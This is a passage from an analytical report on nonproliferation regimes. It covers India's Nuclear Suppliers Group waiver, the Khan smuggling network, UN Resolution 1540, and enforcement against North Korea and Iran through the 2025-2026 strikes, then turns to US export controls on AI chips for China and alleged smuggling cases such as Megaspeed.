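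India later signed nuclear agreements with at least ten supplier states. But a plan for 12 power stations with French and American companies had produced none by 2024, according to Hibbs. Officials from the supplier countries mainly blamed India's rules on who pays after an accident, and costs had also risen. The waiver's clearest benefit has been fuel. Australia, which once refused to sell uranium to India because it was outside the treaty, finalised a supply deal in July 2026. India wants to expand its nuclear capacity from about 8 gigawatts to 100 by 2047.

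### Three groups admit India and one does not

With American support, India then applied to join the suppliers' export control groups. In June 2016 it joined the Missile Technology Control Regime, which had been used to justify blocking its purchase of rocket engines, and gained a say in other countries' purchases. It joined the Wassenaar Arrangement (CoCom's successor) in December 2017 and the Australia Group, which controls materials for chemical and biological weapons, in January 2018.

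None of these three groups requires its members to comply with the NPT. China belongs to none of them, so it could not block India's entry. But it does belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, where India applied in May 2016 and Pakistan a few days later. A meeting in Seoul that June ended without a decision.

China says the Nuclear Suppliers Group should first agree on criteria for all states outside the treaty. Other members have also resisted admitting India and Pakistan, though some accounts blame China alone for the outcome in 2016. Hibbs reports that several important suppliers do not want to admit either country now, even though some have publicly supported India. One official told him India had been "difficult" inside the other groups. Stewart and Sultan add that some non-nuclear states oppose both applications, perhaps because membership could make the applicants' weapons look legitimate.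 India was still collecting promises of support in 2026, including one from Slovakia (*India Gazette's Slovakia reaffirms*).

Membership in the Nuclear Suppliers Group would bring India little extra trade, since the group's waiver already lets it buy what it needs for civilian use. It would bring India status and a say in the rules. India could also block Pakistan's admission, because the group works by consensus.

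Pakistan complains that the suppliers wrote the rules to suit India. In 2016 the Argentine diplomat Rafael Grossi tried to break the deadlock by proposing nine conditions for applicants. Stewart and Sultan find that India had already met several of them under its deal with the United States, such as declaring its civilian plants and signing an additional inspection agreement, while Pakistan would have had to start negotiating to meet them. Another condition would have stopped India from blocking Pakistan, but Pakistani officials feared that another member would block it on India's behalf.

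Sultan had worked for the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons, so he is not a neutral judge, but some of the comparisons are hard to dismiss. Pakistan keeps all its civilian nuclear plants under permanent inspection, whereas inspectors do not visit some of India's. Both countries have export-control laws, and neither has signed the test-ban treaty. But Pakistan had no real experience of licensing nuclear exports, and its leading nuclear scientist had run a smuggling ring.

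The best case for absorbing India is that the old policy had little left to achieve. India was not going to disarm to buy reactors, and the suppliers gained inspections at more Indian plants and a promise not to spread the most sensitive technology. A large country that can make nuclear equipment may do less harm inside the rules than outside them. Sanaa Alvira argues, in a commentary summarised in VCDNP's *Memo from New York* (2026), that India also has an interest in the treaty's survival because the treaty puts at least some pressure on China's nuclear build-up.

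The waiver weakened the suppliers' rule, in place since 1992, that full inspections were a condition of nuclear trade. Nearly every non-nuclear state had accepted that condition, and India then got the trade while keeping its bombs. Imported fuel may also help India's weapons programme by leaving more of its scarce domestic uranium for military use. The waiver made it harder to object to China's reactor sales to Pakistan, although these had begun much earlier. The Carnegie Endowment (2016) described a lack of clarity about the group's mission since the waiver.

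The waiver probably improved India's conduct a little and weakened the suppliers' claim to apply a common standard. No state left the treaty over it, but governments could see that the exemption went to a country Washington wanted as a partner and that Pakistan, in a similar legal position, did not get one.

### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a contractor to Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium. He returned to Pakistan in 1975 with stolen designs and knowledge of Urenco's suppliers. Pakistan soon put him in charge of its enrichment programme.

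Pakistan could not manufacture much of the equipment it needed or buy it openly. Khan's agents bought parts and materials separately from companies in Europe and elsewhere, often through front companies that hid the customer's identity. Many of the goods had ordinary industrial uses, and some fell just outside the export lists. Governments added items to the lists as they learned what Pakistan was buying, and the buyers looked for alternatives. The controls made the programme slower and more expensive, but Pakistan could probably build a bomb by the late 1980s.

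From about 1987 the network was selling as well as buying, and its customers were Iran, North Korea and Libya. By then it depended less on Pakistan, and businessmen in several countries arranged the manufacture, shipping and payment. Dubai was the main trading centre because goods could pass through its free-trade zones with few checks. A Malaysian factory made thousands of centrifuge parts for Libya, and its owners said they had believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry. Other suppliers worked in Switzerland, Turkey and South Africa.

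The Nuclear Suppliers Group had little power over this kind of trade. Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates were not members and lacked proper laws to control such exports, so much of the trade there may have been legal. Several of the network's European members had worked with Pakistan for years and knew how their own governments' controls operated.

American and British intelligence services had been watching Khan for some time. In October 2003 they had the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship carrying centrifuge parts from Dubai to Libya, diverted to Italy. Libya announced in December that it would give up its weapons programmes, and handed over documents and equipment that exposed the suppliers. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004.

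A. Q. Khan said he had acted without the government's authority. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day, but Pakistan kept him under house arrest for five years and never let foreign investigators question him. Many outsiders doubt that he could have moved so much equipment without the army's help. The United States did not press Pakistan very hard on this because it needed the country's cooperation against al-Qaeda.

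### Resolution 1540

A. Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network showed that controls by a few dozen supplier states left most of the world without rules. A new treaty would have taken years, and the countries with the weakest laws might have stayed out. The United States and its partners went to the UN Security Council instead. On 28 April 2004 its 15 members unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which bound all 191 states then in the UN.

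The resolution requires every state to outlaw attempts by "non-state actors", such as terrorists and smugglers, to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Each state must also protect and account for sensitive materials, guard its borders, and control exports and transit. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which gives it power to deal with threats to peace. It set up a committee to receive reports from governments but attached no automatic penalties.

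Many governments supported the resolution's aim but objected to its method. The Council normally uses Chapter VII against a particular country or crisis. Here it set general rules with no end date and told parliaments what laws to pass. India warned that the Council was acting as a legislature and said India would not accept outside standards on matters for its own parliament. Pakistan's ambassador, whose country held an elected Council seat that year, objected that a body in which five nuclear powers had vetoes was not the right one to oversee non-proliferation. He voted for the resolution after its sponsors made changes.

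Supporters replied that all UN members had agreed to carry out the Council's decisions when they signed the Charter. They also pointed out that the Council had passed a similar resolution on terrorist financing in 2001. These arguments answer the legal objection better than the political one, because few governments that agreed to obey the Council in emergencies could have expected it to write their export laws. The sponsors seem to have understood this, since they spent months consulting other states and held an open debate before the vote.

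India and Pakistan had both objected to the resolution, but they soon did much of what it required. Pakistan passed an export-control act in 2004 and India passed a law on weapons of mass destruction in 2005, though both also had their own reasons to look responsible. Stewart and Sultan note that some governments saw the resolution as a stopgap until states could negotiate a treaty on export controls, but no such treaty has followed.

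Almost every state has since reported to the committee at least once, and in 2022 the Council extended the committee's mandate to 2032. But many poorer countries lack the customs officers and technical experts to enforce their laws. Malaysia, where the centrifuge factory had operated, did not pass a comprehensive export-control law until 2010.

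## North Korea and Iran: enforcement against states that resist

Unlike India and Pakistan, North Korea and Iran had joined the NPT. When they resisted inspections, the IAEA, the UN Security Council and above all the United States tried to hold them to their commitment. North Korea has about 26 million people and Iran about 90 million.

North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb 21 years after joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iran has been a member since 1970 and still has no known nuclear weapon, but inspectors can no longer account for its uranium.

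### North Korea leaves twice

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985 at the urging of the Soviet Union, which had offered it power reactors. It did not let inspectors in until 1992. Their samples from Yongbyon, the main nuclear site, suggested that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared. The IAEA asked to see two waste sites, and in March 1993 the government announced that it would leave the treaty. It suspended that decision in June, a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect.

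The next year the United States prepared plans to bomb Yongbyon. Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang and got talks going, and in October 1994 the two governments signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze a small reactor, a plant for extracting plutonium and two larger reactors it was building, and inspectors stayed to monitor the freeze. In return, the United States promised to arrange two light-water reactors, which are harder to use for bombs, by a target date of 2003. It also promised 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready.

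The freeze lasted eight years. Congress was reluctant to pay for the oil, and builders did not pour the first concrete for the reactors until August 2002. Meanwhile, North Korea secretly bought enrichment technology from the Khan network. American officials confronted North Korea about this in October 2002, the oil shipments stopped, and North Korea expelled the inspectors in December.

On 10 January 2003 North Korea again announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It argued that it had already served all but one day of the required three months' notice in 1993. The other members never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid.

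North Korea tested its first nuclear device on 9 October 2006 and five more by September 2017. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that the country had about 50 warheads and enough material for up to 40 more.

### Why pressure on North Korea failed

The Security Council imposed no sanctions for more than three years after the withdrawal. China opposed them, and the United States was preoccupied with Iraq. During that time North Korea extracted enough plutonium for around half a dozen bombs from about 8,000 fuel rods that had been in storage since 1994. The Council imposed its first sanctions five days after North Korea's first nuclear test.

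Attacking North Korea had always looked too dangerous. About half of South Korea's people live in and around Seoul, and North Korean artillery can reach much of that area. In 1994 the Pentagon expected a war to cause hundreds of thousands of casualties within three months. After 2006 there was also a risk of nuclear retaliation.

The sanctions had become severe by the end of 2017. They prohibited North Korean exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles, and limited imports of refined oil to 500,000 barrels a year. But China, which accounts for roughly nine-tenths of North Korea's trade, enforced them unevenly because it feared a collapse on its border more than North Korea's weapons. North Korea also sold coal by transferring it between ships at sea, and it stole cryptocurrency.

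In March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions on North Korea. By then it was using North Korean shells in Ukraine. This case fits well with Coe and Vaynman's theory that non-proliferation depends on cooperation among the major powers.

The Agreed Framework achieved more than its reputation suggests. It probably made North Korea's arsenal much smaller, though it did not prevent one. The country's two larger reactors could have produced enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year, but after eight idle years under the deal they were beyond repair.

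No state followed North Korea out of the treaty. South Korea and Japan had the strongest motive, but both had American protection and economies that depended on foreign trade. North Korea's poverty and isolation also made its example unattractive. Because withdrawal arouses suspicion, a government that wanted a bomb would do better to stay in and work secretly, as Iraq and Libya did. The lack of withdrawals is therefore only weak evidence that the other members were content.

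### Iran and the right to enrich

In August 2002 an exiled Iranian opposition group revealed an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. Inspectors soon learned that Iran had hidden its enrichment work for about 18 years. American intelligence agencies later concluded that Iran had also run a weapons programme until 2003.

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3% to 5%, and bombs usually need about 90%. Centrifuges raise the share by spinning uranium gas.

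Iran claims that Article IV of the NPT gives it a right to enrich. The article does not mention enrichment, and it ties the right to peaceful technology to the promise not to seek weapons. In May 2025 the American vice-president, JD Vance, said Iran could have nuclear power but not the kind of enrichment that leads to a bomb (AFP, *US VP says Iran nuclear talks on 'right pathway'*, 2025). He also claimed that no country had civilian enrichment without having nuclear weapons. The advocacy group NIAC corrected him, naming the Netherlands, Brazil and Japan. Iran has a weaker case than these countries because it has a record of concealment, and other governments can accept enrichment more easily when inspectors can check its purpose.

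Iran suspended enrichment in 2003 under an agreement with Britain, France and Germany, then resumed it in 2006. The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council, which by 2010 had passed six resolutions demanding that Iran stop enrichment and adding sanctions. In 2012 the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil, and the United States threatened foreign banks that handled payments for that oil. Iran's oil exports fell by about half.

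Over the same decade, Iran went from fewer than 200 centrifuges to about 19,000. The sanctions gave it a strong reason to negotiate, but it refused to give up enrichment, and the United States eventually stopped insisting that it do so.

### The 2015 agreement

Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action in July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. The plan was a set of political commitments that no party signed. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work in exchange for relief from sanctions. Ten years later, it had far exceeded the main limits.

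| | Limit agreed in 2015 | Iran in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest enrichment | 3.67%, for 15 years | 60% |
| Enriched uranium | About 203 kg, for 15 years | 9,875 kg |
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | 5,060 of the oldest type, for 10 years | Nearly 22,000 installed, by one estimate |

The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in highly enriched form, as roughly enough for one bomb. The agreement allowed Iran a stockpile containing only about 7 kilograms of uranium-235. By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). That contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for ten bombs after further enrichment. Most of the enrichment work was already done, because the early stages take by far the most effort.

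The negotiators wanted Iran to need at least a year to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, instead of two or three months. Iran also filled the core of its Arak reactor with concrete and agreed to let inspectors monitor centrifuge production for 20 years and uranium mines for 25. Critics objected that the most important limits would expire and that the agreement did not cover missiles.

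President Trump withdrew the United States from the 2015 nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping to the deal's nuclear limits. Iran stayed within the limits for another year, then began to exceed them. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, and that April it began enriching uranium to 60%. The IAEA reports that no other non-nuclear member of the NPT has produced and accumulated uranium enriched to that level.

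Sanctions are unlikely to change a government's conduct unless it expects relief in return for complying. Iran complied and lost the relief anyway, so later American offers were harder to believe.

### The strikes of June 2025

The IAEA had been investigating traces of uranium at undeclared Iranian sites since 2019. On 12 June 2025 its board found Iran in non-compliance. Israel attacked the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed three nuclear sites.

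A Washington think tank estimated that the strikes had knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges and left "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade uranium at the plants they hit, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). The Pentagon estimated that the strikes set the programme back by up to two years.

But the strikes also led to the inspectors losing their access. Until 12 June the IAEA had a good estimate of how much declared uranium Iran possessed. It stopped its inspections when the attacks began, and by the end of the month had decided to withdraw its staff for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Rauf (2025), in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, describes the strikes as a major blow to both Iran's programme and the system for verifying it.

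In September Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume. Inspectors soon returned to many of the undamaged facilities but not to the bombed ones, according to a November statement by the IAEA (2025).

Britain, France and Germany had meanwhile decided to restore UN sanctions through the 2015 agreement's "snapback" procedure. Once a party complained of serious violations, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so China and Russia could not block the sanctions. The sanctions returned on 28 September, but both countries called the move invalid.

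Iran had warned that it would end the Cairo agreement if the sanctions came back. In October a senior Iranian official said it had done so, according to JNS's *IAEA*. Iran formally notified the agency on 20 November, after the board passed another critical resolution. Iran had done little to carry out the agreement before then, so the inspectors may have lost less because of the sanctions than this sequence suggests.

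### The war of 2026

In February 2026 the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said that Iran was not enriching uranium but was trying to get to the point where it could (Reuters, *US says Iran trying to rebuild nuclear programme*, 2026). American and Iranian negotiators met in Geneva the next day. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February, two days after the meeting.

The attacks damaged entrance buildings at Natanz and severely damaged a heavy-water plant. A structure about 350 metres from the reactor at Bushehr, Iran's working nuclear power station, was also damaged, according to the IAEA.

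On 17 June Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum on a future settlement. It would have dealt with Iran's enriched uranium partly by diluting it inside the country under IAEA supervision. On 8 July Trump declared the memorandum over. This account comes from Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت*, a Persian summary of an IAEA report. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Najafi (2026), Iran's ambassador to the agency, accused the United States of violating the memorandum and resuming its attacks.

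By early December, American warships blockading Iran's ports had turned back 163 commercial vessels, according to Gulf News' *Trump says US ‘kicking the hell out of Iran’*. Trump said he would wait until the new year to decide on further action. IBTimes UK's *Trump Delays Iran Decision to January, Says 'Don't Feel Sorry'* reported that Iran's military had threatened to destroy oil terminals across the region if anyone attacked its energy plants.

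### What inspectors can still see

Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities and one smaller location, but in the autumn of 2026 inspectors could visit only the Bushehr power station. The IAEA reported on 13 November that it could not conclude that Iran had kept all its declared material in peaceful use (Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). As Tabnak points out, this does not prove that Iran has diverted any of it.

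The most important unknown is what has happened to Iran's uranium enriched to 60%. Before the 2026 war, the IAEA and Western governments believed that most of it was intact, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. Satellite images had shown regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to tunnels near Isfahan where Iran had stored some of it. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington institute that favours continued pressure, is more cautious. Its *IAEA Refers Iran’s Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026) says that Iran has probably not recovered its enriched uranium, and that it is unknown whether the stocks survived.

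The IAEA also cannot count Iran's remaining centrifuges, because in 2021, four years before the bombing, it lost access to the workshops that make them. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* identifies a tunnel complex at Pickaxe Mountain, near Natanz, as a possible place to rebuild the programme.

Iran was still a member of the NPT in mid-November 2026. In March its lawmakers had introduced a fast-track bill to leave the treaty, repeal the law implementing the 2015 agreement and develop peaceful nuclear technology with friendly states. They sent a withdrawal bill to parliament's presiding board in September, and the deputy speaker said parliament would consider withdrawal (Israel National News' *Iranian official* (2026)). On 15 November a senior lawmaker was still calling withdrawal a demand (Press TV's *NPT withdrawal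 a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026)).

Staying in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has some value for Iran. It can bargain with the threat to leave, and leaving would give the United States and Israel another reason to attack.

### Delay and prevention

The strikes made it harder for Iran to get nuclear weapons. FDD claims they prevented it, but nobody can confirm that while the uranium is missing and the inspectors are shut out. The United States and Israel attacked again after only eight months, which suggests that the first strikes had not solved the problem.

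The 2015 agreement was a delay too, because its limits had end dates. But inspectors could see whether Iran was complying, and other governments would probably have had months to react if it stopped. The bombing destroyed more equipment, but it left the IAEA with much less information about what remained and couldn't destroy what Iran's engineers know about building centrifuges.

Earlier attacks had mixed results. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that Iraq began a secret weapons programme only after the attack. Military defeat in 1991 and years of intrusive inspections ended that programme. Israel bombed a reactor in Syria in 2007, and Syria is not known to have built another. The Syrian project was small and depended on North Korean help, while Iran has thousands of trained people and its own centrifuge industry.

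### Miller's case for the threat of sanctions

North Korea and Iran may be misleading examples of how useless sanctions look. If the threat of sanctions persuades a government never to start a weapons programme, no sanctions follow and nobody records a success. Governments that go ahead are those that expect to withstand the penalties. Counting only cases where sanctions were imposed therefore makes the policy look less effective than it is.

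Nicholas Miller examined this selection problem in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), using data on states from 1950 to 2000, a new list of American non-proliferation sanctions, and detailed studies of South Korea and Taiwan. In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that made such sanctions much more likely. If the threat of sanctions deters states, those that depend on the United States for trade or defence should have become less likely to start weapons programmes after the laws passed.

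Miller found that a credible threat of American sanctions deters governments from seeking nuclear weapons if they have much to lose from a break with Washington. Since the threat became credible, the governments that have sought these weapons have mostly been isolated ones with little to lose, and sanctions have rarely stopped them. South Korea and Taiwan had begun their programmes before then, and they gave them up under American pressure.

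Iran fits this pattern. It was an American ally until the 1979 revolution, but by the time it bought centrifuge technology from the Khan network in 1987, it had few American ties left to lose. North Korea had almost no American ties to lose.

Miller's finding is persuasive, but many states both fear American sanctions and have American protection, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two. The finding also gives Washington little guidance on what to do once a programme exists. Heavy use of sanctions could weaken the threat over time, since a state that has already lost its trade with the United States has less to fear from new sanctions.

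### Who broke the bargain?

The case for enforcement begins with Iran's own consent. Iran ratified the NPT in 1970, and the revolutionary government stayed in the treaty although it had the right to leave. Iran's neighbours have relied on that commitment. If a member can hide nuclear work, refuse to explain it and face no penalty, members that keep the rules are worse off for doing so.

Britain, France, Germany and the United States made this case to the IAEA's board in September 2026, arguing in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) that safeguards are "not optional". They pointed out that the board's own rules required it to report Iran's non-compliance to the Security Council, and that the board had delayed the report for more than a year to give Iran time. The board then voted for the referral by 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions.

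Najafi answered that the attackers had made inspections impossible. He cited two articles of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which allow a state to suspend an obligation if it becomes impossible to perform or if circumstances change fundamentally. He noted that the IAEA had itself pulled its inspectors out for their safety and had never reported the diversion of "even one gram" of nuclear material.

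This is a reasonable defence for buildings in ruins or under threat of further attack. It is much less convincing for the 13 facilities that the IAEA lists as unaffected by the June 2025 strikes, several of which inspectors visited that autumn. Iran has also failed to submit written reports on its material, which require no inspector visits. Najafi told the board that Iran had never suspended its obligations, although its president had signed a law suspending cooperation.

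Iran's complaint about the attacks themselves is stronger. The United States is a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT, and Israel, the other attacker, has never joined the treaty. The IAEA's member states had declared in earlier resolutions that an armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities violates the UN Charter. Yet the IAEA's board has referred Iran to the Security Council and taken no comparable step against the attackers.

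The failed draft from the May 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) offered non-nuclear states no reassurance that nuclear-armed states would not attack them, as Daryl Kimball complained in the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026). A member can therefore be required to be open about its nuclear program without getting any protection from the treaty. The Iranian lawmaker Ebrahim Rezaei made this point when he called continued membership "meaningless" because it had not stopped repeated strikes on nuclear sites (Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*).

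Neither side's breach excuses the other's. Iran concealed nuclear work long before anyone bombed the country, and the United States withdrew from the 2015 agreement while Iran was complying with its limits.

### Have other states concluded that they need the bomb?

North Korea's government often cites Libya, which gave up its weapons programme in 2003. Eight years later, rebels with NATO air support overthrew Muammar Gaddafi and killed him. North Korean state media have presented his fate, and Saddam Hussein's, as proof that disarmed governments fall. Gaddafi's fall may help explain why North Korea won't give up its nuclear weapons, but not why it built them, since it had tested one five years earlier.

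The United States has attacked Iran, which has no nuclear weapons, but not North Korea, which does. Nuclear weapons are not the only explanation, because artillery aimed at Seoul protected North Korea long before it had a bomb. Iran drew its heaviest attacks when it was close to being able to build one, so trying to build a bomb can be more dangerous than either having one or staying well away from it.

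There is little public evidence so far that other governments have acted on this lesson. No state has left the NPT since the strikes, and none is publicly known to have begun a weapons programme because of them. In the IAEA vote of September 2026, Niger was the only non-nuclear state to side with Iran, as China and Russia did. Even Rezaei said that Iran's policy of not seeking nuclear weapons was unchanged. But a government that had drawn the lesson would have reason to hide it, and a year or two is too short for much evidence to appear.

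In polls taken before the strikes, about 70% of South Koreans wanted their country to have its own nuclear weapons, mainly because of North Korea and doubts about American protection. Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, said in 2018 that if Iran developed a bomb, his country would do the same as soon as possible. The kingdom has long resisted American requests to give up enrichment. Both countries are more worried about a neighbour's weapons than about an American attack.

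## United States controls on AI chips for China

China never agreed to go without advanced AI chips, unlike Iran, which had joined the treaty that other governments enforced against it. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell these chips to China, which it would refuse by default. The Netherlands and Japan later restricted sales of the machines that make them. A few other states, including Russia and Iran, face similar rules, but the main target is China, which has about 1.4 billion people, a sixth of the world's population.

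The controls have been in force for four years. Washington has revised them nearly every year, sometimes tightening and sometimes loosening them. In 2026 it licensed a powerful chip that it had banned, and Beijing then kept most of the shipments out.

### What counts as an advanced chip

Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence if it had at least 4,800 TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The connection speed mattered because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once, and slow links leave the chips idle. Nvidia's A100, with 4,992 TPP, was just over the TPP threshold.

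Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links between chips and were legal to sell to China. In October 2023 the Commerce Department stopped using link speed as a criterion and controlled every data-centre chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more. It also controlled weaker chips that had high performance for their size, because buyers could otherwise have combined many of them to get the same result.

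Nvidia then designed the H20 for China. Its TPP was 2,368, just under one of the new thresholds of 2,400, but its fast memory made it good at running finished models, which is called inference. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before Washington required licences for them in April 2025, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report by the American research institute Epoch AI. Washington relented that July, but Beijing then restricted H20 imports.

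### Chips made abroad with American tools

TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. American export law would normally have little to do with a Taiwanese company's sales to China, but the foreign direct product rule extends it to some items made abroad. The rule covers an item if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product.

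Suppose a Chinese company designs an AI processor and orders it from TSMC. The processor may contain no American parts, but TSMC makes it with American machines. If it is powerful enough to fall under the controls, TSMC needs an American licence to send it to China.

The Commerce Department used a version of this rule against the Chinese company Huawei in 2020, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei. When the United States made a similar claim over the Siberian pipeline in 1982, European governments told their firms to defy it. Taiwan has instead added Huawei and SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, to its own list of restricted buyers. TSMC depends on American equipment and customers, so it has a lot to lose from a dispute with the US government.

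In May 2025 the department went further and advised companies that Huawei's Ascend AI chips were subject to American controls. It reasoned that Huawei had probably used American technology to develop or produce the chips, so anyone using them risked punishment, according to the Star Tribune's *China blasts new US rule banning use of Huawei's Ascend*.

Chipmaking equipment is a better chokepoint than the chips themselves. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns, and the Dutch government has never licensed the export of one to China. After talks with the United States in January 2023, Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of equipment that July, and the Netherlands began requiring them for ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet machines in September. Neither country's rules named China as the target.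 When the United States extended its own rules on foreign-made equipment in December 2024, it exempted both countries because they had comparable controls.

ASML had already sold China many deep ultraviolet machines. A chipmaker can use them to make fairly advanced chips by printing a layer in several passes, but this is slower and causes more defects.

### Licensed H200s that stayed in Hong Kong

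On 8 December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip of about 16,000 TPP. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering licences case by case for chips below 21,000 TPP with limited memory speed. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions. Exports to China may not reduce American supply or exceed half the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use. A third party must test the chips in the United States, where they incur a 25% tariff before going on to China. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remain banned.

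In July the department's export-control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Nvidia's licensed sales to China rose to $2.4 billion, about 2% of its revenue, in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped these shipments but did not explain why (CBS News, *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*).

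The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said three days later that there had been "a paucity of orders" from China as it tried to build its own chips (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). But the reluctance came mainly from the Chinese government. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report from earlier that month, cites anonymous sources who said about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 and wanted more. On the unofficial market, a server with eight H200s cost over 6 million yuan (about $900,000), three times the price a year earlier.

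The figure of 600,000 chips is uncertain, because even at $20,000 each they would be worth $12 billion, five times the sales Nvidia reported for the quarter. Still, the tripling of prices indicates that Chinese companies had not lost interest.

### Smuggling and the Megaspeed affair

Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought into China computing power equal to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips, roughly a third of the country's AI compute. The 90% confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI also estimates that smugglers brought in about three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024.

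Its analysts estimated the trade in two ways. On the export side, they added up the chips in indictments and news investigations, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected cases. They assumed that investigators detect between 10% and 80% of the trade, which is the main reason the range is so wide. On the Chinese side, they multiplied the likely number of black-market dealers by the number of chips each sells. The two methods gave broadly similar results.

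About 90% of the alleged total on the export side comes from two cases. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers through another company. The indictment explicitly states that $510 million of them reached China in April and May 2025. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. Neither case is proven, and the estimate would have much less support without them.

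*Geopolitics of AI*, by Epoch AI, reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research organisation, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, mostly at institutions with ties to the government and the defence industry.

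Smugglers use much the same methods as the traders who supplied the Soviet Union. In a case the US Justice Department announced in December 2025, the defendants allegedly lied about who the customers were, relabelled the chips with a fake company's name and declared them as generic computer parts (PC Gamer's *The US gov shut down a $160 million smuggling operation*). American authorities have charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. Selling the chips is legal in China, so dealers there can advertise openly.

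Megaspeed began in 2023 as the offshore unit of a Chinese gaming company, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to press reports that Epoch AI cites. The missing 50,000 might have gone to China. Nvidia said in December 2025 that its own review had found no diversion, and Megaspeed denies breaking any law.

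The Commerce Department had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. In June 2025 its agents inspected the company, and Nvidia put it on a "no sell" list, according to a government statement in Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. The New York Times has reported that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments for eight months. Nvidia says the department had given permission (Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*).

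The case became a political scandal in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after reports of his relationship with Megaspeed's former head, Alice Huang. US officials suspect her of spying for China, but Beijing denies that she did. The US government then confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed but announced no charges. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for looser controls, was back in his job by 23 November.

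### Renting instead of buying

UA.News' *US Justice Department investigates Megaspeed over suspected smuggling of Nvidia chips* cites a Financial Times report that Megaspeed's largest customer is the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Doing business with Alibaba could be legal, because American rules generally let Chinese companies rent chips abroad until November 2026, unless the customer or the use was prohibited.

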